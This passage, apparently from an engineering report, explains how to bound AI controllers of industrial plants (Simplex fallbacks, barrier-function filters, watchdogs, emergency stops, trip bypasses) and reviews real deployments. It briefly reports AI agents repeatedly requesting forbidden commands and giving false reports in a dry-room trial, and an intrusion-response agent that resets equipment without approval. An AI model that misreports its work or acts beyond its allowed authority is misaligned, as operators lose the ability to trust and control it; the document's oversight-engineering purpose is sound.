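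A plant has no equally simple test for whether a setpoint is right. Sha's switch therefore accepts a command, without knowing whether it is right, if the fallback could still keep the plant stable afterward, and rejects it otherwise. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle: its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

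The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within all the limits, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the plant within them from then on. The switch should trigger before the plant leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how much conditions can change between checks.

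Suppose an AI controls the flow into a water tank with a floor area of 2 square metres. The level must stay below 4 metres, and a pump removes 0.3 cubic metres a minute. The switch checks the level every 30 seconds, and the fallback takes a minute to close the inlet valve. If the AI sets the inflow to 0.9 cubic metres a minute, the level can rise 15 centimetres between checks and another 10 centimetres while the valve closes, so the switch has to trigger the fallback at 3.75 metres.

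That calculation assumes the pump keeps running. If it could stop at the same moment, the two rises would be 22.5 centimetres each, and the switch would have to trigger at 3.55 metres. Engineers must decide in advance which failures the fallback should survive, and each one they add narrows the range in which the AI can operate.

They must also decide when the AI gets control back. If it returns as soon as the level falls below the trigger, an AI that still requests 0.9 will fill the tank again, and the valve will open and close repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the fallback stays in charge until the plant meets a separate release condition. For this tank, that could be a level of 3 metres and an operator's approval.

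Simplex is especially appealing for AI that changes often. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat that verification when the controller changes. A chiller program that retrains every day could therefore keep the same switch and fallback. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

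The method has worked on a real aircraft, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. In 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16, and the aircraft dived. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the fallback both run in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash can stop them. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. An owner who installs the switch and the fallback on the AI's own server meets neither condition. The local controller is usually a better place for them, because it keeps working when the server or the network fails.

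### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex switch lets the AI fill the tank at full speed up to 3.75 metres and then takes control away completely. A control barrier function restricts the AI earlier and more gently. Engineers first define the remaining margin, h, which here is the 4-metre limit minus the level. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. An almost empty tank may fill quickly and an almost full one only slowly. At the limit, h is zero and the level may not rise at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes filters that meet this condition while changing the requested command as little as possible.

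Suppose the level is 3.5 metres and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 0.5 metres, so it may shrink by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres a minute. Over an area of 2 square metres, this means inflow may exceed outflow by at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute. The outflow is 0.3 cubic metres a minute, so the inflow may not exceed 0.4. If the AI requests 0.9, the filter reduces it to 0.4.

For any level in this tank, the rule gives

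highest permitted inflow = 0.3 + 0.2 × (4 − level)

| Level (m) | Margin (m) | Highest permitted inflow (m³ a minute) | A request for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | Passes unchanged |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 | Cut to 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Cut to 0.40 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | Cut to 0.32 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.30 | Cut to 0.30 |

Even if the AI keeps requesting too much, the level approaches the limit without crossing it. It rises from 3.5 metres to about 3.82 metres after 10 minutes and 3.98 after 30.

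A larger γ gives the AI more freedom. At 0.1 per minute, the filter starts reducing a request for 0.9 when the tank is only a quarter full. At 1 per minute, it would allow the full 0.9 until the level reached 3.7 metres. The valve would then have to throttle the flow much faster, and the filter would have less time to make up for any delay.

### When the sensor or the model is wrong

The filter gets the tank level only from a sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 metres low. When the true level is 3.5 metres, the sensor reads 3.2 and the filter permits an inflow of 0.46. If the AI keeps requesting more inflow than the filter permits, the true level passes 4 metres in about 10 minutes. The sensor then reads 3.7, and the filter still permits 0.36, which is more than the pump removes, so the level keeps rising towards 4.3 metres.

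A stuck gauge, like the one at Buncefield, has the same effect. If its reading stays at 3.5 metres, the filter keeps permitting 0.4 and the tank again passes its limit in 10 minutes. In both cases the filter works as its designers intended, and its log shows no violation.

Engineers can build an allowance for sensor error into the rule. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes such a method and a test of it on a Segway that used a camera to estimate its position. For the tank, a simple version is to subtract 0.3 metres from the limit. That protects against this error, but the AI can no longer use the top 0.3 metres, even when the sensor is accurate.

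Larger allowances bring other problems. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that its method keeps a system safe when measurement errors are small. Raising its safety parameters strengthens the guarantee, but very high values make the controller react sharply to tiny changes in the reading, which could wear out the valve on a tank. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), methods with fixed parameters can still permit violations when the error varies. Beyond a certain error, one method that adjusts its parameters can guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe region, which for a tank could include levels above the limit.

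The filter's model of the plant can also be wrong. If the outlet pump stops and the filter still assumes an outflow of 0.3, the tank level rises from 3.5 metres to above its limit in about three minutes, even with a perfect level sensor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. A flow meter on the outlet would fix this, but the filter would then depend on another sensor.

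The tank therefore still needs a separate high-level trip, with its own switch and its own means of closing the inlet. The trip doesn't depend on the outflow, the AI's request or the gauge reading. It only has to act when water reaches the switch, which must be low enough for the valve to close in time. A filter that works well can make trips rare, but the owner should still keep the trip in place.

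### Permitted commands that do harm together

Most checks in a filter cover only one setpoint at a time. Suppose an AI may run a building's supply fan and exhaust fan anywhere between 40% and 100%. If it sets the supply to 100% and the exhaust to 40%, both commands pass, but the extra pressure could make some doors hard to open or close. A rule limiting the difference between the two settings would prevent this, but someone has to think of that rule first. An AI with 40 writable points has 780 possible pairs to consider, as well as groups of three or more.

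Simulating the whole plant before each command, as Vyas and colleagues did, can catch combinations that nobody listed, but they acknowledge that it can test commands only against faults that somebody has already modelled. In a real plant, the simulation would also have to allow for worn equipment and inaccurate sensors. A practical compromise is to write fixed rules for the few combinations that could hurt someone and use simulation for those that would only waste energy or spoil a product.

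A value can also become harmful after the filter has accepted it. An airflow that suits an empty meeting room at 8 a.m. is too low when 30 people arrive at 9. If the AI's next request fails, the old value normally stays in force, as it does in a BACnet slot. Du and Chan treat such a failure like a lost message in a network. A filter that checks only new commands will not detect this, so it should also recheck the values already in force and hand over to the fallback when one no longer suits the conditions.

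### How tight the limits should be

An owner can make any filter look safe by blocking almost every command. In Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the agents had to warm a chamber by 0.6°C, but the 3°C limit on cumulative change allowed it to warm by only about 0.5°C. They could still succeed, because a rise of 0.3°C was enough, but one agent kept asking for more after it had used up its allowance, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

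A change limit can also stop the AI from correcting a mistake. Suppose the filter counts every movement, up or down, towards the total of 3°C. An AI that raises the setpoint by 2°C and finds the room too hot can then lower it by only 1°C. The filter should let the AI return to the normal setting at any time, unless doing so would be dangerous.

With Simplex, how freely the AI can act depends on how well engineers understand the fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switch is constrained by their description of the states from which the fallback can recover. If the description is too cautious, the switch takes over from the AI needlessly. Some designs reduce these needless takeovers by combining several fallback controllers. For the tank, a second fallback that opens a large drain would let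 the switch wait longer, as long as the drain works and the water has somewhere safe to go.

The log of refused commands is probably the best way to judge whether the limits are right. An engineer can review the refusals every month and sort the sensible requests from the bad ones. At the dry-room plant, 11 refused requests for chilled water might justify letting the AI adjust it together with the supply air, under a joint rule. The AI should have no say in that decision and no way to change the limits. If a month passes without any refusals, the engineer should send a few forbidden commands to check that the filter still works.

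## Where AI already controls equipment

Companies have let AI send commands to working equipment since at least 2018. Most well-documented cases involve cooling plants, where a bad setpoint usually wastes energy and rarely hurts anyone. AI now also runs a column at a Japanese chemical plant and part of a Saudi gas plant, where mistakes could be much more dangerous.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them by hand, but found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the companies then gave the AI direct control of the cooling. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy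 use, and sends its choice to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions it has little confidence in and checks the rest against limits set by operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. The cloud software and the local equipment communicate constantly, and the system continuously monitors for violations. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The site's ordinary control rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time. The designers also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings.

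Over nine months, the reduction in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with the data centres' past performance. The published graph shows a twelve-month running average, so part of the increase may only reflect months of AI control replacing earlier months in the average.

The AI was sending commands to the data centres' cooling equipment, but it is not entirely clear what kind of AI it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was. However, Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used there.

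### Two chiller plants

The chiller program of Luo and colleagues could control more than the data-centre system, which did not set how many chillers and pumps ran. At one of the two sites, the program could set chilled-water temperatures between 40°F and 52°F and run up to three chillers, but it had to keep at least one cooling tower and one pump of each type running. Fixed rules set the number of chillers because no chiller was allowed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, and the learned model covered only the next 15 minutes.

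An operator had to flip a switch in the building management system before the plant would accept any of the program's commands. Control returned automatically to the ordinary sequence of operations if the program exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Google's team and Trane could also disable the program by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

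In three-month tests, the program saved about 9% of the energy at a university plant that cooled several buildings, and about 13% at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The program alternated daily with the ordinary controls, so the team could compare hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They left out the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. The ordinary controls had been tuned beforehand, so the program was measured against a stronger baseline. However, the tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the program saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

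The program also learned to work around faulty sensors. In some cases, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the program set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the warmest the constraint allowed. This saves energy, but if a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint will produce water at 47°F until the program adjusts. That hardly matters in a shopping centre, but a similar workaround for a chlorine analyser at a waterworks could be dangerous.

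### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. One column at a plant in Yokkaichi extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It runs on waste heat from other equipment and uses steam to make up any shortfall. Weather changes disturb the column's liquid level, so operators had to keep adjusting two valves by hand. Chai (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, reports that earlier attempts to automate the valves with predictive models and fixed rules had failed.

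Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the AI, describes a test in which a reinforcement learning program controlled the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The program set the valve positions directly, whereas the chiller program gave much of its equipment a target. The plant was then part of JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

The two companies introduced the program in stages. It first learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers compared its choices with past and live data. Operators then entered its recommended valve positions by hand, and the companies connected it to the valves only after that. The plant kept its existing interlocks, emergency shutoff and fire protection, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa says the column made only products that met the required standard, and staff had little to do except monitor it.

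In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators calling several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it and return the plant's control system to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant manual control, so the plant still needs operators who can control them by hand.

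The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in all. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI, which had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. By July 2026 the column had completed three years of full operation under AI control, according to Chai, who works for Yokogawa.

It is harder to tell how much of that experience belongs to a single model. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after that year's shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but an owner relying on the operating record would need to know which version produced it.

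### A gas plant, and wary operators

The most ambitious public deployment since then is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several AI agents now directly control the core of the plant's acid gas removal unit. Such units use a liquid called an amine to absorb carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply.

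The first results were 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa announced these figures before finishing a detailed evaluation, and did not say how long the comparison lasted or what it compared the AI with. Chai also lists a planned AI-driven control room at a petrochemical plant in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, but gives no operating results.

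| Installation | What the AI may change | What stays outside its reach | How people take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Cooling settings within operators' limits | The local control system's own limits | They leave AI mode, and the site's ordinary rules take over |
| The two chiller plants | Temperatures, flows, water pressure, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps | The building system's safety checks and the order in which chillers start | They disable the AI, and the sequence of operations takes over |
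| Yokkaichi column | Two valves | Interlocks, emergency shutoff and fire protection | They stop the AI and return to normal operation |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal; Yokogawa does not list the valves or setpoints | The plant's existing safety functions | Yokogawa does not describe this |

There is no public case of an AI writing to a certified safety function. Companies have little reason to publicise one, so somebody may have tried it privately. But suppliers' flagship deployments all leave the safety functions to conventional equipment, as Koelemij recommends.

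Most data-centre operators surveyed by the Uptime Institute in 2025 would not trust AI with equipment settings, but they would trust a well-trained system to analyse sensor data, prioritise alarms or suggest maintenance. Techstrong IT reports that 52% of respondents to the 2026 survey thought AI improved efficiency, down from 58% a year earlier.

Even some suppliers expect slow progress. The industrial software company AVEVA sponsored *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article by MIT Technology Review Insights. In it, AVEVA's product chief expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future and would limit full autonomy to narrow, repetitive tasks. The Yokkaichi column fits that description well, but Fadhili, where several agents work together, goes somewhat further.

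### Restarting equipment to stop an intruder

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an AI agent that defends a plant's network against hackers by restarting its computers and processes. At each step, the agent decides without human approval whether to do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the target, changes its network address and renews its login credentials, which locks the intruder out but may briefly interrupt the plant.

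Le and Stadler tested the agent on a replica whose controllers, tanks and attackers were all software. They did not test it on physical laboratory equipment, and it has not been in service. They recorded 14 days of traffic on the replica, trained the agent in a simpler simulation, and then tested it on the replica in 20 runs against each of three types of attacker. Each run covered 50 minutes of operation.

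The agent cannot see the intruder. It receives six counts of data packets every 30 seconds and uses them to estimate how far an attack has progressed. The best version did nearly as well as an agent that could see everything. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's estimates rely on a model of the attacker's behavior that a real plant would not have.

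The penalties Le and Stadler set explain why the agent might restart a healthy process. The agent loses 10 points for each 30-second step in which an attacker has tampered with a tank, and 3 points for resetting a tank. If the tampering would otherwise last one more step, a reset is worthwhile whenever the agent estimates that tampering is more than 30% likely. The agent could therefore be wrong in most of its resets and still be following its instructions.

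A reset also carries a 3-point penalty, whatever the tank is doing. In a real plant, restarting a controller while a vessel needs cooling could cause the accident the attacker wanted. An attacker who learned which traffic patterns trigger a reset could use the agent to attack the plant. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety. They plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial testbed.

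Speed is the best argument for letting such an agent act alone, since an intruder may do damage before an operator understands the warning. However, an independent trip can protect the vessel in the meantime, whether a hacker or a broken valve caused the problem. Until someone has tested the agent on real equipment, it seems better for the agent to recommend resets and for an operator to decide whether the process can tolerate one.

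### Trucks that started again

In 2023, an autonomous haul truck hit an excavator at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland, Australia. Engineer Steve Yates describes the incident in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), published by the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The trucks had lost contact with their central system, so the excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and got out. The connection came back as he was returning to the cab, and a truck started moving again and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine*, published by Australia's Mining Monthly, adds that the operator could not move the boom out of the way in time and that the collision damaged a cylinder on the excavator's arm.

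Queensland's mines inspectorate investigated the collision. The state regulator, Resources Safety & Health Queensland, told Australia's Mining Monthly that it audits mines' systems and procedures and publishes safety notices to inform the industry about new developments. A representative of the mining union called the collision a failure of safety systems that had exposed a worker to serious harm after "a communications failure and system reset".

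Yates asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation, but does not answer it. A report from WorkSafe WA (2025), the regulator in another state, explains how a similar near miss happened. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped, as they should. The mine sent operators to recover them manually. Staff also began deactivating vehicles in the area, because they believed none of the autonomous trucks could resume.

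Only a "safety bubble" around a vehicle that had lost contact was holding the two trucks in place. Someone deactivated that vehicle, probably believing this made the area safer, and the bubble disappeared. Without a new instruction, the trucks went back to their last command and resumed autonomous operation while the operators were nearby and about to board.

Yates concludes that the software enforcing an AI's limits should run on the machine, so it keeps working when the network fails. That is good advice, but it would not by itself have prevented either incident, because both sets of trucks became dangerous only when they resumed after the outage. They needed a rule that kept them stopped until someone had checked that the area was clear and released them. Trane's switch had a similar purpose at the chiller plants, where much less was at stake.

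Such restarts could be frequent. Yates notes that a connection that works 99.9% of the time can still be down for almost nine hours a year. If each outage lasts five minutes, there would be about 105 a year, and after each one a machine might start moving again while somebody is beside it.

Yates presents the Queensland truck as a case of industrial AI, but nothing in his account suggests that a learned model made it reverse. A fixed program could make the same mistake. The incidents are relevant to AI because any autonomous controller, however good its model, needs a sound rule for when it may resume.

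### How good the evidence is

The test by Luo and colleagues is the most convincing evidence of energy savings, because the AI and the ordinary controls took turns on the same equipment in similar weather. Google compared its AI with past performance, so part of the improvement could have come from milder weather or changes to the equipment. The 40% saving at Yokkaichi applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, and it is measured against manual control. Manual control is a fair baseline for a column that nobody had managed to automate, but the result is not evidence that a plant with good automatic control would save as much.

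Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) similarly warns that reported savings in data centres are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. The best-known figure is still Google's from 2016, a reduction of up to 40% in cooling energy. An owner who expects that much from a new system is relying on a best case from a company with unusually good data and engineers.

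Nearly all the results come from companies that built or sold the AI. Staff of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the chiller study, and Yokogawa published the results from both of its plants. This does not make the figures wrong, and the chiller study openly describes its difficulties. It reports that the plant sometimes removed the AI from control and that one experiment paused in August 2021, but does not give the number of removals or the reason for the pause. Yokogawa reports that it observed no problems during the year-long test, but does not say whether any of the operators who asked to stop the AI did so. Joo and Kim's much smaller trial at the dry-room plant is more useful on this point because they counted refused commands and the agents' false reports.

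Companies also have little reason to announce an abandoned trial. The public evidence on benefits therefore comes mainly from suppliers, and the evidence on failures from accident investigators in other industries, but neither includes a failure rate. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports that 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. Two incidents among so many trucks might mean that dangerous restarts are rare or that few people report them.

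A long period without an accident is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. One of the Yokkaichi staff called the AI's reliability "100%". By the usual arithmetic, 35 days without a dangerous failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, of less than one failure every 12 days, and three years support a claim of less than one a year. The pressure vessel in the earlier example could rupture at most once in 200,000 years, and no trial of an AI will last long enough to test such a rate directly.

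Owners can learn much faster from events that happen often. Suppose a column tripped four times a year under manual control but only twice in its first three years under AI control. If the AI had made no difference, the chance of so few trips would be about 1 in 1,900. Suppliers could publish such counts, along with the hours under AI control and how often and why people or the fallback took over. Yokogawa and Aramco could do this for Fadhili when they finish their evaluation. Other gas plants would learn more about safety from this data than from another figure for steam savings.

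## Human override, emergency stop and fallback

No practical trial can prove that an AI controller will almost never fail, so owners also need a way to take over from it. Staff at Google's data centres, the two chiller plants and the Yokkaichi column could switch the AI off. An off switch protects people only if it still works when the AI's software fails, someone uses it in time, and the equipment then behaves safely.

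### Four ways to intervene

An operator can approve a command beforehand, veto it, take manual control or stop the equipment. Each of these powers depends on different parts of the system.

| Power | What has to work | If the software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a command beforehand | The AI, the network and the operator's screen | No new command goes through, and the equipment keeps its last setting |
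| Veto a command during a waiting period | The same software and a timer | The command may go ahead because nobody could object |
| Take manual control | A route to the equipment that avoids the AI | A switch at the motor still works, but a button on a screen may not |
| Stop the equipment | A hard-wired circuit or a certified safety controller | The stop still works |

Operators can approve or veto the AI's commands through ordinary software, provided the controller refuses those commands when the operator's screen is offline. A screen is also enough for taking manual control of an office's temperature, but equipment that could hurt someone needs a switch wired to it as well. An emergency stop must not depend on the AI's server, the operator's screen or the ordinary network.

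*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop"), people who watch and step in when needed ("on the loop") and people who set goals and review overall results ("over the loop"). It recommends combining the three according to the stakes, because people start rubber-stamping when they have too many decisions to approve. If an operator had to approve every change, a program that sends new settings every five minutes, as the chiller program did, would need 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift.

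CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when to involve a person in an AI's updates to control logic. The same approach suits setpoints. For example, an AI might change a water temperature by half a degree without approval, but need approval to start a chiller.

Taking manual control should also prevent the AI from operating the equipment. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, using one control position must block the others, except for their stop controls. If a technician is running a conveyor from its local panel, the AI can't change the speed, but a colleague at another panel can still stop it.

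Many pumps and fans have a hand-off-auto switch that lets a person override the controller. In "auto" the motor follows the controller, and therefore the AI. In "hand" it runs regardless of the controller's commands, and in "off" it stops. A switch wired into the motor's control circuit works even if every computer in the building has crashed. But on some electronic drives "hand" is a software function, so the owner should check which type is installed. Protective devices such as a high-pressure cutout should stop the motor in hand as well as in auto.

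The switch also has to report its position. Otherwise, an AI may keep sending speed-up commands to a pump that is switched off, or wrongly learn from the lack of response that pump speed makes no difference.

### Emergency stops

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. A single human action must start the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The person pressing the button should not have to think about the consequences first, so the designer must make sure stopping is safe.

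IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. Category 2 is only for changing operating mode, according to *Stop Category*, from the glossary of sensor manufacturer wenglor.

| Category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit cuts the motor's power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine slows down under power, then the circuit cuts the power | Yes |
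| 2 | The machine slows down under power, and the power stays on | No |

Cutting the power immediately is simple, but the machine can take longer to stop. A heavy roller might coast for 40 seconds without power but brake in 3 seconds with its motor on. A category 1 stop, which brakes the machine before cutting the power, is safer in that case, as long as a timer cuts the power even if the braking fails. An AI that "pauses" a robot has probably performed a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, so another command could move the arm while somebody is reaching in.

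Under ISO's rules, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the emergency stop device, and the reset must not start anything. But if an AI's "run" command is still stored in a BACnet slot, a fan that just follows the highest-priority command will start as soon as the stop clears. The controller should require someone to give a new start command after the reset.

Under the European Union regulation, a machine must also not start unexpectedly when its network link fails or returns, and a link failure must not prevent a stop that someone has already ordered. It allows machines in automatic mode to restart on their own only if this creates no hazard. By that standard, the Queensland haul truck should not have moved when its connection came back.

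An emergency stop is a backup to guards and interlocks, and ISO does not allow designers to use it in their place. It also does not protect against unexpected start-up, so a technician still has to isolate the power before repairing a machine.

### When the AI stops responding

A watchdog timer is a small program that clears an AI's BACnet command if the AI crashes. It counts down from a fixed time and starts over whenever the AI sends its regular signal, called a "heartbeat". If the count reaches zero, the controller stops following the AI.

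The AI should send the heartbeat only after it completes a decision. If a separate part of the software sends it, the heartbeat can continue after the model has frozen. The heartbeat should also contain a number that changes every time, because a network device may keep repeating an old message.

A longer timeout prevents needless fallbacks but leaves the equipment running on the AI's last command for longer. An AI that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds sends 2,880 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random, a controller that falls back after one missing heartbeat will do so about 29 times a day, while one that waits for three in a row will do so about once a year. Real losses often come in bursts, so three in a row would happen more often than that. The equipment must also be able to tolerate the AI's last command for the full 90 seconds.

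The example below follows a cooling-water pump in a data centre. The times and speeds are illustrative.

| Time since the last heartbeat | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The AI's server crashes while its command holds the pump at 45% |
| 30 and 60 seconds | Two heartbeats fail to arrive, and the pump stays at 45% |
| 90 seconds | After the third miss, the local controller clears the AI's command, starts the fallback controller and notifies the operator |
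| 4 minutes | The fallback has raised the pump to 65%, and the water pressure is back to normal |
| 20 minutes | The server restarts and asks for 45%, but the controller refuses |
| 1 hour | The operator lets the AI back in |

Before letting the AI control the pump again, the operator should know why it crashed. Its heartbeat signal should have been steady for some time, its readings should match the plant's, and nobody should be working on the pump. The AI should start from the pump's current speed, not from the command it was sending before the crash.

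The fallback controller needs a similar rule to avoid a sudden jump when it takes over. Many simple controllers calculate

output = K × error + I

where the error is the distance from the target, K sets how strongly the controller reacts to it, and I is a running total built up from past errors. Suppose the water pressure is 2 kilopascals too low, K is 5 percentage points per kilopascal, and I is still at 60 from the last time the fallback ran. The output would be 70%, and the pump would jump from 45% to 70% at once. The controller avoids this by first setting I to 45 − 10 = 35, which makes its first output 45%. I then grows while the pressure stays low, so the pump speeds up gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

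If the AI's last command was dangerous, a smooth handover prolongs the danger. The controller should instead go straight to a safe value, even though the change will be abrupt.

A watchdog detects when an AI has crashed, but it can't detect bad decisions from an AI that is still responding on time. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore also want owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. They advise adding the AI's failure modes, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to the site's existing safety and incident procedures.

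### A burner, a cooling pump and an exit door

The right response to a failure depends on the hazard and on what has failed. Losing the AI, for example, is usually much less serious than losing power.

| | Burner | Reactor cooling pump | Exit door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Fuel off | Running | Unlocked for people leaving |
| If the AI fails | Ordinary control keeps the building warm | Local control runs the pump fast enough for the worst case | People can still get out |
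| If the power fails | A spring closes the fuel valve | The pump stops unless it has another supply | The electric lock releases |
| Result of the wrong response | Unburned gas can collect and explode | The reactor overheats | People cannot escape |

A burner and a door can reach their safe states without power, but a cooling pump needs power to keep running. The owner has to buy and test backup power, a second pump or a tank that can supply cooling water by gravity.

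An emergency stop near the reactor should therefore stop the feed and the heating but leave the cooling pump running. This fits the European Union requirement that an emergency stop not create additional risks. A button that cuts all the power would be simpler to build, but it could cause an accident by stopping the cooling pump too.

Not every AI failure is an emergency. A burner's ordinary control and flame safeguard do not need the AI, so they can keep running when a cloud service goes offline. If the burner shut down each time that happened, a network fault in winter could leave a building without heat.

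### Why nobody should freely override a trip

An operator should be able to override the AI, but neither should be able to override a safety trip. The trip is there for when ordinary control and the people supervising it have misjudged the situation. If either could cancel it at will, it would be least reliable when they were most confident in a wrong judgment. HSE lists preventing automatic or manual actions that might start a hazard among the functions of control systems. Firefighters have wider powers over smoke-control equipment, but the codes specify what they may override.

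An operator who suspects a false alarm has a better opportunity to act before the reading reaches the trip point than after. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) value people as a safeguard partly because they can diagnose false alarms and avoid needless shutdowns. If the reading reaches the trip point anyway, the plant should shut down and staff can investigate afterwards.

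Staff still need to bypass trips occasionally. Calibrating a pressure sensor makes it give false readings, and a low-flow trip may need to be bypassed until a pump has started. A good procedure requires someone other than the person doing the work to approve the bypass. The log records the trip, the reason, both people's names, the start and end times, and the protection that replaces the trip. A timer ends the bypass, but it should give a warning first, because restoring a trip during a calibration could shut the plant down.

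Time limits on bypasses matter because, in the pressure-vessel calculation, bypassing the trip for just one day a year raised its PFD above the permitted value. If a bypass is forgotten and left in place for 30 days, the PFD rises to 0.087, about 17 times the permitted value.

An AI should not be able to start or extend a bypass, though it could remind staff that one is about to expire. The owner should also narrow the AI's bounds or switch the AI off until the trip is back in service. The European Union regulation sets a similar rule for machines that must run with a guard open. The mode selector must disable every other mode, which would include an AI's automatic mode. It may allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps operating a control, and only under conditions that reduce the risk. It must also prevent anything that affects the machine's sensors from setting off a dangerous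 movement.

### Whether there is enough time

The rule that a response must fit within the process safety time can be written as

detection + diagnosis + action + equipment response < process safety time

Detection time includes the time the reading takes to reach the alarm or trip point. For automatic protection, PTQ notes that the sensor, signal, logic and valve all add to the response time, and that some sensors have long built-in delays.

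Suppose an AI wrongly closes the cooling valve on a vessel at 100°C. The temperature rises by 5°C a minute, and at 160°C the contents start to decompose, so the process safety time is 12 minutes. An alarm sounds at 110°C. While gas is still flowing into another vessel, the AI closes the outlet of that vessel, which will burst in 40 seconds.

| Step | 12 minutes, operator | 40 seconds, operator | 40 seconds, automatic trip |
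|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reaches the alarm or trip point | 2 min | 10 s | 15 s |
| Person or sensor detects it | 30 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| Diagnosis, or the trip's logic | 2 min | 60 s | 1 s |
| Action | 30 s | 5 s | None |
| Valve moves and takes effect | 1 min 30 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 6 min 30 s | 93 s | 26 s |

The operator saves the first vessel with more than five minutes to spare, but the second bursts while the operator is still working out what is wrong. Faster diagnosis would not help much, because even if it took only 20 seconds, the total would be 53 seconds.

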